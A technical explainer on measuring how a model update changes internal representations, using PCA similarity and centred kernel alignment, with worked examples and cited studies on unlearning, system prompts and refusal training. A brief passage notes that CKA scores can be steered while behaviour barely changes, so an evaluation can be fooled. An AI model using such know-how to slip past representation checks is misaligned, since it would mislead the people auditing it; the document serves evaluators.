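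Measurements by Sun and colleagues suggest that one extreme unit could dominate PC1, though they didn't study principal components. In texts of 200 tokens, with a row for every token, a unit that is 2,557 at the first token (its average in their measurements) and close to zero elsewhere would have a variance of about 32,500. At the more ordinary positions they sampled, the standard deviation was 0.6 or less. If 4,000 other units each had a standard deviation of 0.6, their variances would add up to about 1,400. PC1 would therefore point almost exactly along the extreme unit and would mostly separate first tokens from all other tokens.

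Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this. The extreme value then contributes 2,557 divided by the number of tokens, which is 26 for a text of 100 tokens and 6 for a text of 400, so PC1 would mainly measure text length.

This is likely to make PCA similarity understate the effect of an update. Massive activations hardly depend on the input, so an update could rearrange everything the layer encodes about the text and still leave PCA similarity close to 1. PCA similarity could also overstate the effect. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these activations to one number in the input to a particular block. When that number passes a certain level, the block produces massive activations. A small update that affects this number might therefore create or remove them at some tokens and greatly change the direction of PC1, with little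 change elsewhere.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that between one and five of 768 units dominated the cosine similarities between tokens in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one unit averaged 180 and the others averaged close to zero. After they removed that unit, the recalculated similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones. These "rogue dimensions" affected the models' predictions much less than they affected the similarities.

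Massive activations are essential to the model. When Sun and colleagues set those in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their average values made no difference, so an evaluator who wants to study what a layer encodes about its inputs can leave them out of the PCA, but should check separately whether the update changed them.

Removing the first token is enough for some models, such as LLaMA2-13B. In Mixtral-8x7B, massive activations also occur at punctuation and at words like "and" and "of", so it is safer to search for them. As a rule of thumb, Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the layer's median.

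Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each unit by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. For a before-and-after comparison, both models need to be standardised with the original model's averages and standard deviations, because standardising each model separately would set every shift to zero. Standardising can also leave PC1 undefined, as it does in the four-input example by making both variances equal to 1. Real layers have many correlated units and usually still have a direction of greatest variance, but the gap between the variances of PC1 and PC2 needs checking again after standardising.

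### What two directions leave out

Even with all these corrections, PCA shift measures movement in only two directions. If the average activation of a layer with 4,096 units moved in a random direction, the movement within the plane of PC1 and PC2 would typically be about 2% of the full distance. Real updates aren't random, and they may well move the average more along directions in which the activations already vary. The simplest safeguard is to compute the full distance between the two averages, ‖m′ − m‖, and state what share of it lies in the plane.

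The average activation can also stay the same while the activations for individual inputs change. If an update moves the activations for half of the probe set by 5 units in one direction and those for the other half by 5 units in the opposite direction, the shift is zero. Using separate probe sets for the forget and retain data helps when the two halves correspond to these groups, but not when the changes cancel within one of them.

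Detecting change C requires a different additional measure, because C alters neither the average nor PC1. Projecting the changed activations on the original components and recomputing the variance along each one reveals the change, because the variance along PC2 falls from 0.5 to 0. With thousands of units, the same comparison yields thousands of ratios, and components with small variances may still matter to the output. An update that erased only such a minor component would leave PCA similarity at 1 and PCA shift at 0.

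## Centred kernel alignment: definition and computation

CKA compares two models' tables of similarities among the inputs. Unlike PCA similarity, it uses all the principal components, though it gives them very unequal weights. It can also compare layers of different widths, because the tables have a row and a column for each input rather than for each unit.

### From activations to a score

The most common version, linear CKA, takes three steps:

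1. Run the probe set through both models and subtract each unit's average from its column. This gives the centred activation matrices X for the original model and Y for the changed one.
2. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their centred activations, so it is positive if both inputs deviate from the average in similar directions.
3. Treat each Gram matrix as one long list of n² numbers and take the cosine between the two lists.

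CKA = K·L / (‖K‖ ‖L‖), where K·L is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of K·K.

In the four-input example, the original activations already have an average of zero, and their Gram matrix is:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 9 | -9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | -9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 |

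The original matrix has length √(4 × 81 + 4 × 1) = √328. Change A rotates all the points together, which preserves every dot product, so CKA is 1. Change B adds (5,0) to every point, which centring removes, so CKA is 1. Change C turns the four entries of 1 and -1 into zeros. The new matrix has length 18 and its dot product with the original is 324, so CKA is 324 / (18 × √328) = 18/√328, or about 0.994.

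Without centring, change B would score 0.15, because the added 5 would dominate every dot product. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) introduced the centring step to help choose a similarity function (a kernel) for a classifier. On one of the paper's datasets, the correlation between a kernel's alignment with the correct labels and the accuracy it gave was 0.95 with centring and -0.45 without it.

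### What a Gram matrix has to do with learning

The entries of a Gram matrix also determine how training on one input affects the scores for others. If we take one gradient step on the last layer's weights using only input i, the scores for input j change in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs' activations. In the original example, a step that raises a score for input 1 lowers that score by the same amount for input 2 and leaves it unchanged for inputs 3 and 4.

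Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, turn this into an exact result. They take two models with identical outputs, update each one's last layer on a single input, and measure how far their predictions then differ. The squared differences, summed over all the inputs with the step size and gradient scaled out, equal the squared distance between the two uncentred Gram matrices. The distance between the centred matrices gives a lower bound on this sum. Two models with identical outputs can therefore respond differently to relearning, and the distance between their Gram matrices measures by how much, at least for one step on the last layer.

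The bound holds in only one direction. Two models with identical centred Gram matrices can still diverge because of a difference that centring removed, such as change B.

### The same number from pairs of units

The Gram matrices grow with the square of the number of inputs. For 100,000 tokens, each one has ten billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Kornblith and colleagues give an equivalent formula that avoids them. Written out, K·L is a sum over pairs of inputs, and each term is a product of two sums over units. Changing the order of summation gives a sum over pairs of units instead:

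K·L = ‖YᵀX‖², so CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product, over all inputs, of one unit's activations in the changed model with one unit's activations in the original. For a layer of 4,096 units, this matrix has about 17 million entries and uses 67 megabytes, however many inputs there are. For change C, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 18, and 18² gives the same 324 as before. The Gram matrices are smaller than YᵀX when there are fewer inputs than units.

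The numerator in this form is a sum of squares, so CKA can't be negative. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't have the arbitrary signs that complicate PCA similarity. CKA is 0 only if no unit in one model is linearly correlated with any unit in the other.

### Where the formula comes from

Dividing the numerator by (n - 1)² gives the usual estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. When dot products measure similarity, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one model and every unit of the other. This version detects only linear relationships, but with some other kernels, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent.

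HSIC depends on scale, so multiplying one model's activations by 10 multiplies HSIC by 100. Dividing HSIC(K,L) by the square root of HSIC(K,K) × HSIC(L,L) removes this dependence and gives CKA. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) point out in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, a statistic that Robert and Escoufier described in 1976.

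Because CKA is normalised, it can't detect an update that only halves every activation. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study the unnormalised alternative, the distance between the two centred Gram matrices rather than their cosine. They prove that a sample can give an unbiased estimate of the squared distance but not of CKA. For change C, the distance is 2 before the paper's division by the numbers of units and inputs. This is 11% of the original matrix's length of 18.1, though CKA is only 0.6% below its maximum. Both figures correspond to an angle of about 6 degrees between the matrices. A cosine changes little at small angles, so CKA scores of 0.99 and 0.999 can reflect a larger difference than they seem to.

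### What CKA ignores

CKA stays the same if we rotate or reflect a layer's activations, reorder its units, multiply all its activations by the same number or add the same vector to each activation vector. It changes if we stretch some directions more than others. A fourth change to the example multiplies the second coordinate of every point by 3, which moves the last two points to (0,3) and (0,-3).

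| Change | CKA with the original | Right answers with the old last layer | Could a new last layer get all four right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rotation) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B (adds (5,0)) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C (second coordinate set to 0) | 0.994 | 2, and two ties | No |
| Second coordinate × 3 | 0.78 | 4 | Yes |

The stretch has by far the lowest score but is the only change that leaves every answer right. Csiszárik and colleagues produced the same effect in a trained image classifier. They inserted a linear layer that initially left its input unchanged, then trained it to lower the CKA between its input and output while preserving the network's predictions. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy.

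Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be sensitive to unequal stretching. If a measure ignores both rotation and the separate scaling of each unit, it must ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (allowing reflections). Although the next layer can undo any invertible linear map, they prove that a measure that ignores all such maps fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples.

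Suppose X and Z are n-by-p activation matrices with p ≥ n, and the rows of each are linearly independent (no row is a weighted sum of the others). Add p - n rows to each matrix to make it square and invertible, and call the results X′ and Z′. The map A = X′⁻¹Z′ is invertible, and XA = Z. A measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Z the same score against any third representation. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, such a measure couldn't distinguish a trained layer's activations from random numbers.

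They also argue that the relative sizes of directions, meaning how much the activations vary along each one, are important. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes the effect of further training. A rotation doesn't change the course of training in the linear case. Separately trained networks also have similar largest components, which suggests that the sizes are informative.

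These arguments concern separately trained networks, where unit 7 in one has no special relation to unit 7 in the other. Fine-tuning keeps the same units, and the later layers still have weights that fit the old coordinates. Ignoring rotation is then less useful and can hide a real change. In the first row of the table, for example, CKA is 1 even though every answer is wrong. Csiszárik and colleagues also note that trained models don't tolerate arbitrary rotations of their activations.

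A simple safeguard is to compute the cosine between each input's centred activations before and after the change, and average over inputs. For change A this average is 0. If the average cosine is low but CKA is high, the layer has probably rotated, and the later weights need checking to see whether they rotated with it. CKA is the better choice when someone may have disguised a copied model by rotating its weights, because the rotation doesn't change the CKA score.

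### Large components decide the score

To see how much each principal component contributes, let uᵢ be the list of the n inputs' positions along component i, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance along that component. The Gram matrix is a weighted sum of one simple matrix per component:

K = n × (λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …).

The changed model has its own lists u′ⱼ and variances λ′ⱼ. The dot product of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ and u′ⱼu′ⱼᵀ is (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)², the squared overlap of the two lists. Within one model, different components have no overlap. Inserting both sums into the definition of CKA cancels n and leaves

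CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ(uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² × √Σⱼλ′ⱼ²).

PCA similarity compares c₁ and c₁′, which are directions in activation space, while CKA compares patterns over the inputs. Change A rotates c₁ by 90 degrees but leaves each input at the same position along the rotated direction, so PCA similarity is 0 and CKA is 1.

The formula multiplies two variances, so the weight of a component that hardly changes is roughly its variance squared. A component with 9 times the variance of another then gets about 81 times the weight. In the example, the variances are 4.5 and 0.5. The second component has 10% of the variance but only 0.25/20.5, or 1.2%, of the weight, so erasing it in change C barely lowers the CKA.

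When one component has nearly all the variance, CKA is close to (u₁ · u′₁)² and the other components have little effect on it. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found that long runs of consecutive layers in very wide or deep image classifiers had CKA scores near 1 with each other. These layers shared one dominant component, and taking it out of the activations removed most of the similarity.

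### The layer-matching experiment

CKA became popular largely because of a 2019 test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a small ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They excluded the output layer and, for each of the remaining nine layers in each network, looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks. With a good measure, the most similar layer should be the one in the same position. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

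The main alternatives to CKA were forms of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Averaging the squares is essentially the CKA formula without the variance weights, so a component with very little variance counts as much as one with a lot.

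Two variants are designed to reduce the influence of tiny components. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest components, and in this test it kept enough to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activations.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers to match. They recorded activations at four points in each sublayer, so the last column gives a range.

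| Measure | Image classifiers | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

On the image classifiers, CKA was almost perfect, while the CCA measures scored barely above chance or below it. HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation, reached only 22.2%. On the transformers, every measure did far better than chance, and linear CKA had no clear advantage. Its lowest score, 73.6% of matches, came from activations recorded just after the residual connection, the point closest to the residual stream that researchers often record in language models. CCA with squared correlations scored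 95.2% there. The results may differ between the two experiments because the transformer's layers all have the same width and the classifier's don't.

The test also differs from a before-and-after comparison, in which the corresponding layers are already known. It shows that CKA can tell layers apart in separately trained classifiers, but not that CKA can detect a small, targeted update to one layer.

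### Linear and RBF kernels

The main alternative to the dot product for measuring the similarity of two inputs is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(-d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the inputs' activations. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling a layer has no effect. The rest of the calculation is the same, but it needs the n-by-n matrices, because the shortcut through pairs of units works only for dot products.

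A small bandwidth σ makes RBF CKA depend more on which inputs are close neighbours. With σ at 0.4 of the median distance, change C scores 0.89, because merging the third and fourth inputs alters the RBF kernel. With σ equal to the median, it scores 0.98. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) shows that, in general, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as σ grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/σ².

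A very small bandwidth can make RBF CKA less reliable. In the layer-matching test on image classifiers, it found 99.1% of the matches with the bandwidth set to 0.4 of the median distance, but only 80.6% at 0.2. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the two kernels in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), nearly everyone now does the same, so a CKA score with no stated kernel is probably linear. Computing both scores is worthwhile for a before-and-after comparison, with the RBF bandwidth fixed in advance.

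### Computing CKA in minibatches

Large probe sets may not fit in memory, so Nguyen and colleagues process them in minibatches, small groups of inputs that pass through both models together. They average each of the three HSIC values in the CKA formula over the batches before dividing. Averaging the batches' CKA scores would give a different number.

The method needs an unbiased estimator of HSIC, because the usual one is too high for small batches. The unbiased estimator is an average over groups of four different inputs. If the batches are random, every group of four is equally likely to be in the same batch, so the average over many passes converges to the value for the whole probe set. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through the test data ten times. *Objectives Matter*, a 2023 study of image transformers, found no noticeable difference between batch sizes from 32 to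 1,024.

Linear CKA can also be computed exactly in one pass. The method sums XᵀX, YᵀY, YᵀX and each unit's activations over the batches without centring, then corrects for the means at the end. The result is the ordinary CKA of the full probe set, including its bias. When some units have large means, as those with massive activations in language models do, the correction subtracts large numbers from each other and can lose accuracy, so the running totals should be in 64-bit precision.

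## Where centred kernel alignment misleads

CKA can be 0.95 for unrelated layers and close to 0 for layers that carry the same information. These errors have known causes, and most are quick to check for.

### Too few inputs

The score of roughly p/(p + n) for two unrelated random layers of p units on n inputs, mentioned earlier, comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Suppose that all the activations are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, a sum of p squares, so it comes to about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0 with a variance of p. The parts of the CKA formula are then:

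- K·L: the n diagonal positions contribute about p² each and the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, which gives np².
- ‖K‖² and ‖L‖²: the diagonal again gives np², but the squares of the roughly n² off-diagonal entries can't cancel and add n²p.

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p/(p + n).

With 200 inputs and 4,096 units, an update that replaced a random layer's activations with new random numbers would lower its score only from 1 to 0.95. The score stays high because both Gram matrices, which hold the similarity between each pair of inputs, are close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Their diagonal entries are large because each input is compared with itself, and their other entries are close to zero because random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to each other.

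For layers that vary more in some directions than in others, the same derivation holds with p replaced by (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. This effective number of directions equals p if all the variances are equal, and it is close to 1 if one component dominates. Two unrelated layers with 50 effective directions would score about 0.2 on 200 inputs.

The debiased version of CKA removes the cause by discarding the diagonals:

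1. Set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero.
2. From every other entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n - 2. Then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n - 1)(n - 2).
3. Take the cosine between the two corrected matrices.

Székely and Rizzo published this correction in 2014, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper. Debiased CKA runs from -1 to 1. For unrelated random layers, it averages around zero with a standard deviation of about √2/n for n inputs, or 0.007 for 200 inputs.

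The debiased score still needs a reasonable number of inputs, because with only four, the correction leaves too little of the matrix to compare. In the four-input example, the corrected matrix of the original model has -10/3 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 and 5/3 for the other pairs. After change C, which sets the second coordinate to zero, these values are -3 and 3/2. The new matrix is 0.9 times the original, so the debiased score is 1, even though the layer can no longer distinguish inputs 3 and 4.

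In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy and colleagues used both versions to compare a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 units. The ordinary score rose steadily with the number of units. An approximation they quote gives 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest. The debiased score stayed at zero. Ordinary CKA can therefore make a wide layer look more similar to a reference than a narrow one, even when neither is related to it.

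The same problem appeared in real data when two image classifiers were compared with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the brain responses, so that they no longer matched the pictures, hardly changed the ordinary score. The debiased score was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for correctly matched brain scans. Only the debiased score reproduced the known pattern that early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later ones. For recordings of magnetic fields outside the head, the debiased score showed no similarity, while the ordinary score was clearly positive and would have suggested a match.

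Debiasing adds almost no computation, so there is little reason to report the ordinary score alone. It matters less for comparing two versions of one model than for testing a model's origin, where the ordinary score could make unrelated models look related. But without it, scores from probe sets of different sizes aren't comparable. The harmless fine-tuning baseline is still needed, because debiasing corrects only for chance similarity.

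### Small but decisive directions

Change C lowers ordinary CKA only to 0.994, because the weight of each component grows with the square of its variance. Other measures weight the components differently. CCA ignores their variances. Procrustes distance scales both centred activation matrices to the same length, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference. The corresponding similarity is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖. CKA uses the sum of the squares of these singular values, and *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) identifies this as the reason CKA depends so heavily on the largest components.

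The table applies the three measures to the four-input example.

| Change | CKA | Procrustes similarity | CCA, average squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate set to 0 (change C) | 0.994 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| First coordinate set to 0 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Second coordinate × 3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |

The first two changes do equal damage, since each makes one pair of inputs indistinguishable, but only CCA gives them the same score. CCA is still not necessarily the best choice, because its score would change just as much if the lost direction contained only noise.

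Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a larger version of this test on BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. They deleted the last layer's principal components one by one, smallest first, and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left. They counted a deletion as detectable once it produced more dissimilarity than there was between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

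| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (originally 80%, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA detected a difference, only about 23 directions remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA, a CCA variant that gives more weight to important correlations, was the most sensitive, but it failed the study's other test because it also responded strongly to differences caused only by the random seed. The difference between seeds is a lenient threshold for a before-and-after comparison. Using harmless fine-tuning as the baseline could reveal smaller deletions.

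Deleting only the largest component can lower CKA sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested this on artificial representations whose component variances follow a power law, with the first component holding about 60% of the total. Removing that component cut CKA to 0.27 and Procrustes similarity to 0.39. Debiased CKA was almost the same, at 0.26, because debiasing corrects for the number of inputs and not for the extra weight CKA gives to high-variance components.

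Klabunde and colleagues review tests of how well similarity scores track changes in behaviour, in which no measure was consistently best. In tests on BERT and on image classifiers, Procrustes distance generally tracked these changes better than CKA or PWCCA. When researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, both CKA and Procrustes distance did better than CCA.

A useful check is to remove the original model's largest component from both sets of activations and compute CKA again. If the score drops from 0.99 to 0.7, the other components had changed, and the largest one had kept the first score high. For a question about particular information, such as whether a layer still separates two classes, a linear probe is a more direct test than any of these scores.

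### A few dominant inputs

A single input can dominate CKA, just as a single direction can. Suppose the example layer has a third unit that doesn't affect the network's output because the last layer's weights on it are all zero. In the original model the unit gives 0 for every input, and an update makes it give 10 for the third input. All four labels stay correct and the other two units are unchanged, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.30. As the new value grows, CKA approaches 0.07.

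An outlier can also hide a change. If the third unit outputs 10 for the third input in both models, and an update sets the other two units to zero for every input, inputs 1, 2 and 4 become indistinguishable, but CKA is still 0.97.

The effect can also occur without an extreme activation in a single unit. If a group of inputs all move by the same vector, the distances within the group and within the rest stay the same. But as the group moves further away, the Gram matrix increasingly reflects only which inputs belong to it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) studied such shifts in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, and Murphy and colleagues cite their finding that CKA is sensitive to them. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues also gave several layers of a network CKA scores chosen in advance while hardly changing the network's behaviour.

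Dominant inputs also arise without any manipulation. Nguyen and colleagues found that long runs of layers in large image classifiers score close to 1 with each other because they share one dominant component. In their follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), they traced this component to a few images that shared a simple feature, such as background colour, and produced unusually large activations in those layers. When they left these images out of the comparison, the block of similar layers disappeared. They also constructed artificial images with the same feature and confirmed that it caused the large activations.

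The dominant images differed between training runs, so the same layer in two networks trained from different seeds could look dissimilar mainly because of a few images. In language models, the first token of a text often has massive activations, so it could similarly dominate the comparison if every token has its own row.

To find dominant inputs, an evaluator can sum the squared entries in each row of the centred Gram matrix and calculate each input's share of the total. If a few inputs account for most of the total, the evaluator should report CKA with and without them. Scaling every centred activation vector to length 1 also limits their influence, but it discards real differences in length. Neither step reliably protects against someone who trains a model to produce a particular score. In that case, the evaluator also needs behavioural tests and measures with other weightings.

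### Small changes barely register

CKA responds weakly to small changes because it is a cosine. Any change in the Gram matrix is the sum of a part parallel to the original matrix, which only rescales it and has no effect on CKA, and a part at right angles to it. If the whole change is at right angles and its length is ε times that of the original matrix, then

CKA = 1/√(1 + ε²) ≈ 1 - ε²/2.

A 10% change therefore gives 0.995 and a 30% change gives 0.958. The table inverts the formula.

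| CKA | Size of the change at right angles, relative to the original Gram matrix |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 48% |

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, derive the same behaviour from the activations. If Δ is the change in the centred activations X, they show that

1 - CKA ≤ 2‖Δ‖² / ‖XᵀX‖,

apart from terms that are negligible when Δ is small. The terms proportional to ‖Δ‖ cancel, because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. Halving a small change in the activations therefore cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter. The inequality sets only an upper limit. For change C it allows a drop of 0.22, but the actual drop is 0.006.

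In their study of unlearned language models, Xu and colleagues give a looser bound, in which the drop in CKA is at most proportional to the relative change in the Gram matrix. This is consistent with the quadratic result, because anything that shrinks with the square of a small change also stays below a multiple of the change itself. But the bound is a poor estimate of the drop. With a constant of 1, a 10% change would suggest a drop of 0.1, which is 20 times the true value. Their formula for the average over layers also omits the division by the size of the original Gram matrix, so it depends on the scale of the activations, unlike CKA.

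The quadratic response affects how we should read the threshold Usama and Chang used. They compared the activations of 17 language models with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), leaving the weights unchanged, and counted a layer as modified if its CKA was below 0.95. On average, persona prompts modified 50% of the layers and safety instructions modified 7%. But at every layer, a linear probe could identify the type of prompt from the change in activations with at least 85% accuracy, compared with 21% for guessing. Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions but don't act on them deeply.

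CKA's properties provide another explanation. A threshold of 0.95 allows the Gram matrix to change by up to a third of its size at right angles to the original. A prompt that adds the same vector to every token's activations is easy for the probe to recognise, but it has no effect on CKA because centring removes that vector. Each CKA score also came from the tokens of a single query, usually far fewer than the layer's units, and was calculated with the ordinary formula, which is biased upwards when there are so few tokens. Usama and Chang justify the threshold with a control comparison under identical prompts, which gave 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They place 0.95 about 300 standard deviations below this, but these figures give about 16. The separation is still clear enough to show that scores below 0.95 are unusual under identical prompts, but it does not show that little has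 changed when a score is above 0.95.

For small updates, 1 - CKA or the angle whose cosine is CKA is better to report than a CKA score rounded to two decimals. A score of 0.995 corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees, and 0.958 to 16.7 degrees.

### When the score and the behaviour disagree

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, trained three vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to refuse harmful text requests. They then tested the models with images containing written requests of the same kind. LLaVA's share of harmful responses to these images fell from 86% to 1%, yet the debiased CKA between the original and changed models on harmful images, computed from 100 samples, was still 0.95.

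Balaji and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training on images and testing with text, which gave six combinations of model and direction. In the other five, a lower CKA went with a greater effect on the kind of input not used in training. They suggest that in LLaVA the training moved a shared decision boundary near the output, with little change in the representations. This is plausible, since a refusal may depend on only a few directions. However, they describe the score of 0.95 as "almost no change", which is too strong because that score could correspond to a 33% change in the Gram matrix.

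Balaji and colleagues also tested the text-trained models on 90 images that presented harmful requests in more varied ways. LLaVA failed to refuse 69% of them, and an automatic safety classifier judged 16% of its responses unsafe. The two figures differ because the first includes garbled answers, while the classifier misses many unsafe ones. The drop to 1% had therefore overstated how thoroughly the behaviour was gone, which is consistent with the high CKA. However, a large change in the representations didn't make the refusals robust in InstructBLIP, the model with the earliest and deepest drops in CKA. It failed to refuse 58% of the same images, and the classifier judged 19% of its responses unsafe.

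CKA measures how much each layer's pattern of similarities changed, not the direction of the change, so two instructions with opposite aims can produce the same scores. In Usama and Chang's results, safety instructions and an instruction telling the model it had no restrictions produced almost the same pattern of CKA scores across the layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang take this to mean that both instructions use the same computational pathways, but the similar scores don't establish that.

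CKA can also fall when a layer has lost no information. *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) considers two layers that contain the same k informative directions, where the second also has many units with strong, irrelevant noise. The noise makes the second layer's Gram matrix nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and CKA falls to √(k/n) or less, where n is the number of inputs. With 2 informative directions and 200 inputs, that is at most 0.1. The same effect makes two noisy layers look alike. Debiasing doesn't restore the score, because the noise still dominates the off-diagonal entries.

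Qian and Pehlevan wanted to train networks that solved a task in different ways. If they had penalised a new network's CKA with an earlier one, training could have lowered the score just by adding noise to the same solution. They instead penalised how accurately a linear regression could predict the earlier network's activations from the new ones. Noise in the new network doesn't reduce this accuracy as long as the shared information is still there.

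The same regression is a good check on a low CKA score. An evaluator predicts the original activations from the changed ones and measures the share of variance explained along each original component. For change C the result is 100% along PC1 and 0% along PC2, which shows that the layer kept PC1 and lost PC2. The evaluator must fit the regression on some inputs and test it on others, because with more units than inputs it can fit anything.

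Two networks can match unit by unit and still have a low CKA, because differences in scale between units have a similar effect to noise. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines two levels of agreement between networks. In the weaker one, a linear map plus a constant vector converts one layer's activations into the other's. In the stronger one, every unit in one network matches a unit in the other. For networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the stronger definition allows a different scaling factor for each matched unit. Tripling the second coordinate in the four-input example meets this definition but lowers CKA to 0.78, and larger factors bring it towards 0.11.

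The score also doesn't identify which features two layers share. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) explain that they track individual features during training because similar representations can contain different features, and dissimilar ones can support related features. They offer this as background and don't test it, but the examples above show how both can happen.

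Model stitching tests more directly whether one layer can replace another. It feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connection, and measures how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on image classifiers and found that their similarity scores could differ greatly on artificial images that one network represents in the same way as the original test images. The paper also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, unlike the accuracy of a stitched network.

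### When CKA is good enough

Despite these failures, there is good evidence that CKA can rank large changes correctly. Within the 14 smaller models in Usama and Chang's study, prompts that changed the activations more also pushed more layers below the CKA threshold (rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.95). CKA agreed almost perfectly with Procrustes distance (correlation 0.99). Across all 17 models, answers from those with more modified layers also varied more from prompt to prompt (rank correlation 0.76).

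Usama and Chang also tested whether the layers with low scores mattered. They ran each model with a system prompt but replaced the activations of its five lowest-scoring layers with those from a run without the prompt, then did the same for the five highest-scoring layers. Replacing the activations of the lowest-scoring layers changed the format of the answers more in 16 of the 17 models. This supports using CKA to locate large changes, even if its threshold misses smaller ones.

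Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA also works across different network designs. They used it to find meaningful correspondences between the layers of image classifiers with and without residual connections, which they could not find with the other measures they tested. They also used it to identify when extra depth had become harmful in networks without residual connections.

CKA also needs little computation and no labels or training. It takes only one pass of the probe set through each model and a few matrix products. For 10,000 inputs and 4,096 units, these products take about 500 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in about a second.

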